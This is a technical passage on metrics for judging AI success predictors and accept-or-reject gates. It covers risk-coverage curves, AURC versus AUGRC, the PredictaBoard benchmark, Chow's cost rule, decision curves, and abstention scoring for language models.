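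Some papers instead plot an accuracy-rejection curve, which shows accuracy on the accepted inputs against the share of inputs rejected. It contains the same information, since accuracy is one minus selective risk and the rejection rate is one minus coverage. For example, accepting six of the ten inputs gives a selective risk of 0.17 at a coverage of 0.6, or an accuracy of 0.83 at a rejection rate of 0.4.

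Both curves depend on the predictions only through their order, so Platt scaling with a positive α leaves them unchanged. Unlike the ROC curve, they also depend on the system's accuracy.

### The limit set by accuracy

If a system succeeds on a fraction p of inputs and a gate accepts a larger fraction c, at most p/c of the accepted inputs can be successes, so selective risk is at least 1 − p/c. For the ten inputs at a coverage of 0.8, this minimum is 1 − 0.6/0.8, or 0.25, which the predictor reaches.

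Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, use this limit to check whether a target is feasible before comparing confidence scores. They had language models diagnose real patients from lists of clinical findings. On ultra-rare diseases, eight small open models put the right disease first in at most 4.6% of cases. If a gate accepted a tenth of those diagnoses, at least 54% of the accepted ones would be wrong even with a perfect ranking. One model, Qwen-32B, stated confidences with an AUROC of 0.90 on these diseases, but the 54% minimum still applied because so few of its diagnoses were correct. The larger DeepSeek-V4 models were right in 15.8% to 22.4% of cases, so their accuracy didn't rule out a low risk at 10% coverage.

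Once the target is feasible, the result depends on which score the gate uses. Jiang and colleagues also tested Exomiser, a diagnostic tool that ranks genes by how well they match a patient's symptoms. It was right in 13.3% of the ultra-rare cases. When the gate accepted only the 10% of these cases with the largest score gap between the top two candidates, accuracy rose to 29.0%. The top candidate's score alone did not work reliably as a gate.

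### The area under the curve

Researchers who compare many predictors usually want one number for the whole curve. The most common choice is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all coverages:

AURC = (1/n) Σ R_k

R_k is the selective risk when the gate accepts the top k of n inputs. A lower AURC is better. For the ten inputs, AURC is 0.189. A random ranking would average 0.40, the overall error rate, and a perfect ranking would give 0.113.

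AURC thus partly measures the AI system, because a system that often fails has a high AURC even if its predictor is perfect. Excess AURC subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking, which leaves 0.189 − 0.113 = 0.076 for the predictor in the table.

Accuracy still affects the score after the subtraction, because the amount a bad ranking adds to AURC depends on the number of failures. On a large test set with error rate e, a random ranking has an AURC of e and a perfect one has e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e). The random ranking's excess is therefore −(1 − e) ln(1 − e), which is 0.306 for a system with 60% accuracy but only 0.049 for one with 95%. By this measure, random predictions for the 95% system score better than the predictor in the table, which ranks 20 of its 24 pairs correctly.

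*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, instead divides the excess AURC by the difference between the AURCs of a random and a perfect ranking. This relative AURC is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one, whatever the accuracy. For the ten inputs, it is 0.26.

### The objection to AURC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to how AURC weights individual failures. A failure at rank k counts towards the selective risk of every gate that accepts k or more inputs, and it counts most when the gate accepts few others. Its total contribution to AURC is

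(1/n) × (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/n).

Input 4 contributes 0.110, input 7 0.048, input 9 0.021, and input 10 0.010. If the top-ranked input had failed, it would have contributed 0.293, more than the four actual failures combined.

As a result, rankings with the same accuracy and AUROC can have quite different AURCs. The three rankings below each contain six successes (S) and four failures (F), with 20 of the 24 success-failure pairs in the right order. The middle one is the ranking in the table.

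- S S S S S F F F F S has an AURC of 0.167.
- S S S F S S F S F F has an AURC of 0.189.
- S S F S S S S F F F has an AURC of 0.208.

AURC can get worse even when accuracy and AUROC both improve. Suppose two systems each handle 20 inputs. System 1 fails on the four inputs ranked 11th to 14th, and System 2 fails on the three ranked 1st, 19th and 20th.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 85% |
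| AUROC | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| AURC | 0.108 | 0.188 |
| Selective risk at 50% coverage | 0 | 0.10 |
| Selective risk at 70% coverage | 0.29 | 0.07 |

The single failure at the top of the ranking accounts for 96% of System 2's AURC. Nearly half of that AURC comes from gates that accept three inputs or fewer, which few operators would run.

### Generalized risk and AUGRC

Traub and colleagues propose averaging a different quantity. Generalized risk counts accepted failures as a share of all inputs, including the rejected ones:

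generalized risk = failures accepted / all inputs = coverage × selective risk

For the ten inputs it is 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Unlike selective risk, it never falls as coverage grows. Each failure adds 1/n at every gate that accepts it, so a failure's total weight decreases linearly from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

The area under this curve is called AUGRC. It follows exactly from accuracy (acc) and AUROC:

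AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)² / 2

With an AUROC of 0.833 and an accuracy of 0.6, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 0.08, so AUGRC is 0.12. The area under straight lines joining the origin and the ten points is also 0.12. All three rankings above score 0.12. System 1 scores 0.080 and System 2 scores 0.054, which reverses the order of the two systems.

AUGRC is half the probability that two randomly drawn inputs are either both failures or a failure and a success with the failure ranked higher. With a perfect ranking, only the both-failures term remains. Subtracting that term and dividing by acc × (1 − acc) gives 1 − AUROC, so accuracy drops out, which it doesn't with excess AURC. When accuracy is fixed, as when a paper compares several predictors for one AI system, AUGRC ranks the predictors exactly as AUROC does, so reporting both adds no new evidence.

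Traub and colleagues tested whether the choice of metric matters in practice by ranking 13 confidence scores for image classifiers on six datasets. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the six. They averaged ranks over 500 resampled test sets and used each metric to choose separate training settings for some of the methods. On the original test sets, with the same settings for both metrics, the membership of the top three changed on only two datasets, although some lower-ranked scores moved by several places. The choice of metric therefore does affect the rankings, but part of the change on five datasets probably comes from choosing different settings.

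On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one method had better accuracy and better ranking than another but a worse AURC. Four of the first method's 446 errors, made with very high confidence, produced the first four peaks in its risk-coverage curve. The images behind such errors were ambiguous or had the wrong label. AURC is therefore especially sensitive to grading errors, because a correct answer that the key marks as wrong will often rank near the top by confidence.

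### The case for AURC

In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) interpret AURC by considering an operator who must accept a certain share of inputs (the coverage) and wants the lowest possible selective risk at that share. If the required coverage is unknown and every value is equally likely, AURC estimates the expected selective risk.

Under the same assumption, AUGRC is the expected number of accepted failures per input received. If a hospital receives 1,000 queries and its gate accepts 100, of which 10 get wrong answers, selective risk is 0.10 and generalized risk is 0.01. A clinician reading an accepted answer needs the selective risk. Generalized risk is more useful for estimating how many errors will get through each week, but a gate can lower it simply by accepting fewer queries.

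Franc and colleagues had already proposed the plain average of generalized risk as a substitute for AURC, because it is easier to train a model on. They correctly state that AURC is at least as large as this average, but their claim that it is at most twice as large does not hold in general. For System 2, the average is 0.058, so AURC is more than three times as large. The upper bound fails when there is an error at the very top of the ranking, which is the case Traub and colleagues complain about.

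Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested 16 confidence functions for detectors of malicious Android apps. They considered AUGRC but kept excess AURC as their main measure of ranking because they wanted a metric that emphasizes confident errors. Such errors are dangerous here because the gate never refers them to an analyst. The researchers accepted that excess AURC depends on accuracy and also reported a standard measure of detection performance.

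The argument is weaker than it seems for the deployment they simulate. Their quota for rejections averages 11.7% of incoming apps, so coverage is about 88%. At a fixed coverage, every accepted failure counts the same, whether its confidence ranks first or just above the threshold. AURC's extra weight on the most confident errors matters only to someone who might accept far fewer inputs. The choice of metric also had little effect on their results, since the two metrics' rankings had a correlation of 0.91. This is compatible with Traub and colleagues' finding, because the top few places can still change at that correlation.

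System 1 has the lower selective risk below 55% coverage, and System 2 has the lower risk above it. An operator who already knows roughly how many inputs the system must handle can't choose between them using either area. That operator should compare selective risk at the likely coverages, or average it over that range only. Traub and colleagues suggest a similar measure, a partial AUGRC, for applications where some coverages are irrelevant. For a general benchmark with no particular user in mind, AUGRC is the safer summary because a single mislabeled input at the top of the ranking can't dominate it.

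### Use with language models

Language model researchers have not settled on one area metric. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calls AURC a popular summary metric and uses the standard formula. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes AURC for treating minor and serious errors alike. Its alternative gives each error its own penalty, then averages the usefulness of a model's responses over all coverages. As in AUGRC, the weights on the responses decrease linearly down the ranking. But the main comparison of 20 models uses only two scores, one for answering and one for refusing. It therefore tests whether the models answered the right questions, and provides little evidence of how well finer confidence scores would rank their answers.

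Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, shows how the range of coverages can affect a comparison. An earlier study sampled several answers at each step of a model's reasoning and measured how much they varied. It counted the final answer as reliable if the variation never increased from one step to the next. Cochran compared this yes-or-no flag with a simpler score, the variation at the last step, using four open models on two sets of mathematics problems. By AUROC, the simpler score did better in all eight combinations of model and problem set. By the area under the risk-coverage curve, it did better in seven when the area included the whole curve and in six when the area stopped at 73.7% coverage. The earlier study did not state which range it used.

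### Estimating the area from a test set

Programs calculate the area in different ways, which matters on small test sets. The average of the ten selective risks is 0.189. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) defines AURC as an integral over coverage from 0 to 1 and approximates it by joining the points with straight lines. Selective risk is undefined at zero coverage, where no inputs are accepted. That one point doesn't affect the exact integral, but the approximation needs a rule for the stretch before the first accepted input. Assuming zero risk at zero coverage gives an area of 0.169 for the ten inputs. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) starts at the first accepted input and divides by the width of the remaining range, which would give 0.187. AUGRC also depends on the method. A plain average of the ten generalized risks gives 0.14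 instead of 0.12. These differences shrink as the test set grows, but with a hundred inputs, recalculating the values is still safer than comparing them across papers.

Ties can cause larger errors. If a predictor always outputs 0.6, any threshold accepts either all the inputs or none, so its curve has one point, at full coverage and a risk of 0.40. A program that sorts the ten inputs will break the ties arbitrarily, perhaps by their order in a file, and could report any AURC from 0.113 to 0.738. Herzog and colleagues avoid this by giving each tied input the average error of its group, which gives the correct AURC of 0.40.

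Ties also affect comparisons at a fixed coverage. Cochran had planned to test whether a learned filter accepted fewer wrong answers than the yes-or-no flag at the same coverage. One of the filter's two inputs could take only six values, so many answers had the same predicted probability and the threshold accepted them in large blocks. In one case, coverage was 0.873 instead of the intended 0.593. The filter showed no clear benefit in this first analysis. With ties broken at random to match the coverage exactly, it showed a statistically significant improvement over the flag in both main tests.

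Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, studied how well a sample's AURC estimates the AURC of the population it was drawn from. In the population AURC, a failure's weight is −ln u, where u is the share of inputs ranked at or above it. The table compares this with the weight in AUGRC, 1 − u.

| Position of the failure | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
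|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| Top 10% | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| Middle | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% of the way down | 0.11 | 0.10 |

A sample shows only an input's rank among the other test inputs, so u has to be estimated. The usual formula for AURC does this implicitly, and its estimates are least reliable where the weights are largest. In a sample of 100, Zhou and colleagues' formula gives the top-ranked input a weight of 5.2 with a standard error of about 1.3, compared with a standard error of only 0.1 in the middle of the ranking. Adding more inputs doesn't make the top weight more precise, but it reduces that input's effect on the average.

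Zhou and colleagues prove that the usual estimate is slightly biased in general but converges on the true value, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as √(ln n / n). They also drew batches of 8 to 1,024 inputs from image and product-review test sets and compared each batch's AURC with that of the whole set. As batches grew, the usual estimate approached the full value, while the plain average of generalized risk stayed well below it. One area therefore can't serve as an estimate of the other, though this doesn't count against AUGRC as a metric in its own right.

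Selective risk is noisy at low coverage because it is calculated from few inputs. If a gate accepts a tenth of 500 test inputs and the system fails on two of those 50, the selective risk is 0.04 with a standard error of about 0.03. Resampling the test inputs many times and recalculating the curve each time shows how much of the difference between two sets of predictions could be due to chance.

Pooling data from several sources causes the same problem for risk-coverage curves as for AUROC. The Pap smear study split its data into five parts and recalibrated the classifier separately for each, so the same confidence could mean different things in different parts. The study warns that the AURC of the pooled predictions can differ appreciably from the average of the five separate AURCs, and it bases its conclusions on the separate ones.

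## PredictaBoard and coverage at a fixed error tolerance

An operator who can tolerate an error rate of, say, one in ten needs to know what share of inputs a gate can accept without exceeding that rate. PredictaBoard ranks language models by this share. It scores each model together with a success predictor, because even an accurate model is less useful behind a gate if nobody can tell which of its answers will be wrong.

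### Data and rules

The benchmark consists mainly of stored results. Pacchiardi and colleagues collected the scores of 41 language models on 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with up to ten options, in subjects such as law, engineering and biology. For all the models except three versions of GPT-4o, they also have scores on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult tasks. Researchers can use these results to build and test a predictor without running any of the models.

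PredictaBoard divides MMLU-Pro questions into fixed sets for training and testing predictors. It uses BIG-Bench Hard only for testing, to show how well predictors work on unfamiliar kinds of question. A predictor may not use the model's output. Researchers can submit a new predictor for the stored results, a new language model to pair with the supplied predictors, or both.

The supplied predictors use only the text of the question. They convert it into numbers using OpenAI's embeddings, the older Word2Vec or FastText methods, or simple word counts. A classifier then predicts success from those numbers. The three classifiers are XGBoost and logistic regression with either an l1 or an l2 penalty, which limits the weights. Combining 41 models, four kinds of input and three classifiers gives 492 baseline pairs of model and predictor. Pacchiardi and colleagues also fine-tuned small language models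 as predictors, but left them out of the paper because they were not competitive.

### The predictably valid region

PredictaBoard's main measure is the predictably valid region (PVR), the largest coverage at which selective risk stays within the error tolerance. PredictaBoard labels the PVR by the required accuracy, so "0.8 PVR" means the PVR at an error tolerance of 20%.

For the ten inputs, the region is 60% at a tolerance of 20%, because the top six are the largest group that stays within the tolerance. Accepting only the top four would exceed it, but this doesn't change the result, because a gate with a threshold of 0.60 accepts the top six. An operator who raised the threshold to 0.80 to be more careful would get a higher error rate. At a tolerance of 10%, the region is 30%, because the top three inputs are all successes and every larger group exceeds the tolerance.

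A single outcome can change the region greatly. If the system had failed on input 5, coverage at a tolerance of 20% would have been 30% instead of 60%. If it had failed on input 1, coverage would have been zero, because no group of top-ranked inputs would have had an error rate of 20% or less. A small change in the tolerance can also have a large effect. Coverage stays at 60% as the tolerance rises from 20% to 24%, then jumps to 80% at 25%.

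A system's accuracy limits the size of the region, as it limits selective risk. At a tolerance of t, a system with accuracy p can't exceed a coverage of p/(1 − t). A system whose overall error rate is within the tolerance gets 100% coverage with any predictor, including one that always outputs the same number.

### Results on MMLU-Pro

The AUROC results are similar to those for Winkler's score, on which the best pairs scored only about 0.15. Most of the 492 pairs ranked questions little better than chance, some did worse, and the best AUROCs were close to 0.7. No method of converting questions into numbers was consistently better than the others across the 41 models.

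The next table shows the coverage of some of the best pairs, all of which use OpenAI's embeddings. The last row gives the limit p/(1 − t) for GPT-4o, which got 75.6% of the questions right in both versions listed. (One of the paper's tables assigns the l1 and l2 penalties the other way round, so these two labels may be swapped.)

| Language model | Classifier | 20% tolerance | 10% tolerance | 5% tolerance |
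|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Logistic regression (l2) | 84.8% | 19.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Logistic regression (l2) | 80.8% | 22.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Logistic regression (l1) | 78.8% | 16.2% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | XGBoost | 78.8% | 5.1% | 1.0% |
| Tess v2.5.2 (based on Qwen2 72B) | Logistic regression (l2) | 24.2% | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Logistic regression (l1) | 23.2% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
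| GPT-4o | Perfect ranking | 94.5% | 84.0% | 79.6% |

The high figures at a tolerance of 20% are due more to GPT-4o's accuracy than to its predictors. GPT-4o was wrong on 24.4% of all questions, so a gate had to remove only a few errors to bring the error rate down to 20%. Reaching 10% requires a much better ranking of the questions. At that tolerance, the best predictor accepted 22.2% of the questions, about a quarter of what a perfect predictor could accept.

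A different pair has the highest coverage at each tolerance. Tess covers less than a third as much as the two leading pairs at 20%, but more than either of them at 5%. Those two pairs also change order between 20% and 10%, which the area under the accuracy-rejection curve doesn't show because it is 0.850 for both.

Some of this reordering is probably noise. The test questions printed in the paper are numbered up to 2,162, which suggests a test set of roughly 2,200. With about 1,900 answers accepted, a 20% error rate has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. GPT-4o's error rate rises only from 20% to 24.4% as coverage goes from 84.8% to 100%, so each point of error corresponds to about 3.5 points of coverage. The four-point gap between the two leading pairs could therefore be due to chance.

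The noise is worse at a tolerance of 5%. Coverage of 5.1% means about 110 questions with at most five errors, and coverage of 1.0% means about 22 questions with at most one. Every published figure is a multiple of 1/99, so the calculation probably checked only 100 evenly spaced points on each curve. If so, a coverage just under 1% could have been reported as zero.

Predictors for the low-accuracy language models could not beat a constant prediction. Of the 41 models, 23 got fewer than a third of the questions right, and the weakest scored about 11%, close to what guessing among ten options would give. Pacchiardi and colleagues suspect that the predictors overfit, because OpenAI's embeddings, the richest input, did worst on these models and simple word counts did best. Guessing probably contributes too, because nothing in a question shows whether a guess will be correct.

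### Confident predictions on faulty questions

For GPT-4o (August) with the l2 classifier, the paper lists the five failures with the highest predictions and the five successes with the lowest. The failures had predictions between 0.94 and 0.97. Most were on short, simple questions, and the paper attributes the mistakes to the language model, since the predictor had good reason to expect success.

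But at least three of the five questions are faulty. One asks for an expression equivalent to 3 × (4 × 7), and four of its ten options equal 84. Another asks for the two basic types of cell and lists "Procaryotic and Eucaryotic" and "Prokaryotic and Eukaryotic" as separate options. A third asks which statement about meiosis is not true, and two of the four statements are false. GPT-4o may have answered all three correctly and been marked wrong because the answer key accepts only one option for each.

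These questions have a large effect at strict tolerances because they rank near the top. At 5%, a gate needs 19 successes to offset each failure. This pair has zero coverage at that tolerance, and a corrected answer key might well raise it. Poor predictors therefore can't account for all of the drop in coverage between 20% and 5%, although five questions are too few to say how much of it comes from bad marking.

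The five successes with the lowest predictions, from 0.35 to 0.39, are all long law questions. The predictor may have learned that GPT-4o often fails on law and given low predictions to the whole subject. None of the 492 baselines uses only the subject of the question, so the results don't show how much of an AUROC near 0.7 comes from recognizing subjects rather than from telling hard questions from easy ones within a subject. Researchers could test a subject-only baseline on the existing data without running any model again.

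### Results on BIG-Bench Hard

Coverage was lower when predictors trained on MMLU-Pro were used to predict success on BIG-Bench Hard. At an error tolerance of 20%, the best pair accepted 49.5% of the questions. The best pair at 10% accepted 4.0%, and no pair accepted any questions at 5%. AUROCs ranged from roughly 0.35 to 0.60, and calibration worsened even more than ranking.

GPT-4o took the top places on MMLU-Pro but has no results on BIG-Bench Hard, so the fall from 84.8% to 49.5% can't be attributed to unfamiliar questions alone. Llama 3.1 70B offers a fairer comparison. At a tolerance of 20%, its best listed coverage fell from 23.2% to 11.1%, even though models generally got more questions right on BIG-Bench Hard.

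The best predictors also changed. All the leading pairs on MMLU-Pro used OpenAI's embeddings, but FastText did better on BIG-Bench Hard. The leading model there was a variant of Qwen 2.5 72B, and its coverage at a 20% error tolerance was 49.5% with FastText and at most 37.4% with OpenAI's embeddings. A developer who chose a predictor by its MMLU-Pro score would therefore have picked a worse one for BIG-Bench Hard.

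### A threshold chosen with hindsight

PredictaBoard defines the threshold as the lowest one that keeps errors within the tolerance on the test questions. Operators have to set the threshold before knowing the outcomes, so the published coverage is somewhat higher than they should expect.

At a tolerance of 20%, the effect is probably small for GPT-4o, because the error rate comes from nearly 1,900 answers. It is larger at 5%. Suppose a model's true error rate is 10% on the 1% of questions with the highest predictions. On 22 such questions, it would make at most one error about a third of the time, and the pair would then get credit for at least 1% coverage at a tolerance of 5%. Searching every threshold and listing the best of 492 pairs creates many more chances for a lucky result like this. The small positive numbers in the 5% column are therefore weak evidence that any of these gates would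 keep errors below 5% on new questions.

An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the threshold on separate questions, then reporting both coverage and error rate on the test set. Having two numbers makes ranking harder, but it would show whether a gate stays within its tolerance.

### Newer models and stronger predictors

The strongest models in PredictaBoard date from 2024. Thirty-eight of the 41 come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that stopped updating in 2025 (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). Many are amateur variants of the same few base models, including four altered copies of Mistral 7B, so they vary less than the same number of unrelated models would.

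Much smaller models have since nearly caught up with GPT-4o. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025) lists an MMLU-Pro accuracy of 72% for a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The strongest current models almost certainly get more than 80% right, so they would reach 100% coverage at a 20% tolerance even without a useful predictor. To compare predictors for these models, PredictaBoard would need stricter tolerances or harder questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues plan to add stricter tolerances, because the baselines' coverage falls almost to zero below 5% and such low error rates are crucial where failures could be catastrophic.

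PredictaBoard seems to have had no later release. Its website has the baseline results but no leaderboard of new entries. Some later studies use MMLU-Pro with newer models but test a different skill. For example, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, for an answer, a short justification and a probability of being correct, all in one response. PredictaBoard's current rules would exclude these probabilities because the model gives them along with its answer.

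The baselines leave plenty of room for improvement. XGBoost ran with its default settings, and none of the predictors used the language model's activations, although the rules allow it. In experiments by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, who include Pacchiardi, activation probes did slightly worse on trivia than logistic regression on OpenAI's embeddings, but better on unfamiliar subjects. They beat the best alternative by 10 to 22 AUROC points on people's birth years and by 4 to 15 on Olympic medals.

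Probes might therefore reduce the losses on BIG-Bench Hard, but many of its tasks require reasoning, and probes failed on mathematical word problems. Testing this would require running the open models again to record their activations, which isn't possible for GPT-4o. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, also partly by the same researchers, instead predicts success from each question's demands, rated on 18 rubrics.

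The closest thing to a successor is a competition at NeurIPS 2026, a machine learning conference. Entries closed on November 20, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open*. Under the rules in Stanford AIMS Lab's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, each team submits a program that takes a question and a description of an AI system and returns a probability of success. The description covers the system's model, scaffold and reasoning effort. All the test questions come from hidden benchmarks that teams could not train on.

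The program makes its predictions six times, after seeing 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 of the system's results on the benchmark. The organizers compute a Brier score at each stage and average the six scores, giving the first and last half as much weight as each of the others. Every combination of system and benchmark counts equally, however many questions it has.

Hidden outcomes and unfamiliar benchmarks make this a stricter test than PredictaBoard's, but it doesn't measure coverage at any error tolerance. A program can also improve its score by using the first few results to estimate the system's success rate on a benchmark and then predicting that rate for every question, which doesn't help a gate choose among the benchmark's questions.

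## Scoring accept-or-reject decisions by their costs

A fixed error tolerance limits the wrong outputs a gate accepts but assigns no cost to the successes it rejects. At a tolerance of 10%, a gate gets no credit for accepting a large group of inputs with an error rate of 11%, even if checking them all by hand would cost far more than the errors. An operator who can compare the cost of errors with the cost of checking can instead score a success predictor by the total cost of the resulting decisions.

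### Chow's rule

Let a rejection cost 1, an accepted failure cost L, and an accepted success cost nothing. If a person handles each rejected input for $5 and a wrong output that gets through does $100 of damage, L is 20. (The $5 should include the expected cost of the person's own mistakes.)

For an input with success probability p, accepting has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, and rejecting costs 1. Accepting is at least as cheap when (1 − p)L ≤ 1, which means

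p ≥ 1 − 1/L.

This is Chow's rule, from 1970. The threshold is 0.5 when L is 2 and 0.95 when L is 20. If the predictions are calibrated, no other gate that uses only a(x) has a lower expected cost.

The exact probability matters only near the threshold. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the threshold is 0.8, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. When costs differ between inputs, the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets a separate threshold for each input. A hospital assistant might need a threshold of 0.5 for questions about opening hours (L = 2) and 0.98 for questions about drug doses (L = 50).

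The next table applies the rule to the ten inputs.

| L | Threshold | Inputs accepted | Cost of accepted failures | Cost of rejections | Total | Reject everything | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 1 to 5 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1 to 4 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 1 to 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 24 |

At L = 4 the predictor gives no benefit, because the cost of 4 for the failure on input 4 cancels the savings from avoiding four rejections. At L = 5 the threshold is 0.80, so the gate still accepts input 4, and the total cost of 11 is worse than rejecting everything. The cost falls at L = 6 only because the threshold is now high enough to reject input 4. A larger test set would give a smoother pattern. The predictor's AUROC and Brier score are the same in every row, so neither shows at which values of L the gate is worth using.

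### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers make the same comparison with a measure called net benefit. If an accepted success is a true positive (TP) and an accepted failure is a false positive (FP), net benefit at threshold t is

NB(t) = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

With t = 1 − 1/L, the factor t/(1 − t) equals L − 1. Accepting an input avoids the rejection cost of 1, so an accepted success saves 1, and an accepted failure, which costs L, has a net loss of L − 1. Net benefit (NB) is therefore the average saving per input compared with rejecting everything, and the total cost over n inputs is n × (1 − NB).

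For the ten inputs, net benefit is (4 − 1 × 2)/10 = 0.2 at L = 3, (3 − 1 × 3)/10 = 0 at L = 4 and 3/10 = 0.3 at L = 6. These values give the totals of 8, 10 and 7 in the table. Accepting everything has a net benefit of −0.2, −0.6 and −1.4 at the same values of L, which gives totals of 12, 16 and 24.

*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the threshold t from the profit of treating a sick patient and the loss from treating a healthy one, and notes that the ratio between them is subjective and varies among clinicians and patients. A decision curve allows for this variation by plotting net benefit against t. *Decision curve analysis* explains that the method dates from 2006 and compares a model with treating everyone and treating no one over a range of reasonable thresholds.

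For a gate, the defaults are accepting everything and rejecting everything. On the ten inputs, rejecting everything has a net benefit of 0, while the net benefit of accepting everything falls from 0.6 at t = 0 to 0 when t equals the base rate. The predictor beats both defaults at every threshold above 0.10 and up to 0.95, except from 0.75 to 0.80, where it does no better than rejecting everything. An operator with a particular L only needs the net benefit at t = 1 − 1/L.

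Net benefit is noisy when L is large, because one accepted failure cancels many successes. Suppose a gate accepts 300 of 500 test inputs, the system fails on three of them, and L is 50. Net benefit is (297 − 3 × 49)/500, or 0.30, with a standard error of about 0.17.

### Cost curves and Brier curves

Computer scientists developed a similar tool, the cost curve, which plots loss instead of benefit. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) compares the two and shows how to convert one into the other.

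In the version they use, the horizontal axis is the same as a decision curve's. With FN for the number of rejected successes, the loss is

loss = 2 × [(1 − t) × FN/n + t × FP/n].

A gate that always accepts the same inputs traces a straight line as the costs change. A cost curve takes the lowest of these lines at each point, as though the operator always knew the best threshold. A Brier curve, which Hernández-Orallo and two colleagues introduced in 2011, instead uses the threshold from Chow's rule, so it also reflects errors in calibration. If b is the base rate and BC(t) is the height of the Brier curve, then

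NB(t) = b − BC(t) / [2(1 − t)].

| L | Net benefit, predictor | Brier curve, predictor | Brier curve, reject everything | Brier curve, accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

At a given threshold, the predictor with the higher net benefit always has the lower loss, so the choice between the two plots doesn't matter. Millard and colleagues warn that this equivalence doesn't hold for averages over several thresholds.

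Suppose an operator has two equally common kinds of input, one with L = 2 and one with L = 10. Predictor A's net benefit is 0.03 higher on the first kind, and predictor B's is 0.05 higher on the second, so B has the higher average net benefit. The Brier curve multiplies each difference by 2(1 − t), which is 1 for the first kind and 0.2 for the second. A's loss is therefore 0.03 lower on the first kind and only 0.01 higher on the second, which gives A the lower average loss.

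The right average depends on why L differs. The operator should average net benefit if rejections cost the same for both kinds and failures on the second kind do more damage, and should average the loss if failures do the same damage for both and rejections of the second kind cost less. In Millard and colleagues' medical examples, each set of assumptions held only in special circumstances, and they recommend working out the costs for the case at hand.

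### What miscalibration costs

Chow's rule treats each prediction as a true probability. If we halve every prediction in the table of ten inputs, the highest becomes 0.475, so at L = 6 the gate rejects everything, at a cost of 10 instead of 7. If we instead move every prediction halfway towards 1, the gate accepts inputs 1 to 5 and the cost is 11. Overconfidence is the more dangerous error when L is large, because the cost of accepted failures grows with L, while rejecting everything costs 10 whatever L is.

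*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports earlier findings that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities contain large errors. An alternative is to pick the threshold that would have given the lowest cost on past inputs, without treating the predictions as probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes rules that do this using the ROC curve. These rules still require the costs, so for users who don't know them, the paper proposes limiting the rejection rates instead.

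At L = 4, the best threshold for the ten inputs accepts only the top three and gives a total cost of 7 instead of 10. That figure is optimistic because the threshold was chosen after seeing the outcomes. A single tuned threshold isn't enough for the hospital assistant, whose questions have different costs. It needs either predictions that are right at both 0.5 and 0.98 or a separately tuned threshold for each kind of question.

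Millard and colleagues suggest adding a second line to the decision curve, showing the net benefit of the best threshold at each cost ratio. The gap between the lines is the amount by which recalibration alone could increase net benefit. In their simulation of 10,000 patients, the gap was substantial at thresholds between 0.1 and 0.6. For the ten inputs at L = 4, the gap is 0.3. The equivalent line for a Brier curve is the cost curve, and the area between the two is the calibration part of the Brier score. For the ten inputs, this area is 0.047, the value obtained earlier by fitting a non-decreasing function to the outcomes.

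A decision curve can also show which of two models to use when one discriminates better and the other is better calibrated. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One had a higher AUROC (0.67 versus 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor can't choose between them from those facts alone, but can compare their net benefit at the doctor's own threshold, because net benefit takes both discrimination and calibration into account.

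### The same penalty for models that may abstain

A language model that can answer "I don't know" makes the same decision as a gate. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) propose giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a mistake, and stating t in the question. The total score divided by the number of questions is then exactly the net benefit. A model that answers with probability p of being correct expects p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points, which is positive only if p is above t. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. (The paper misprints the middle value as 2.)

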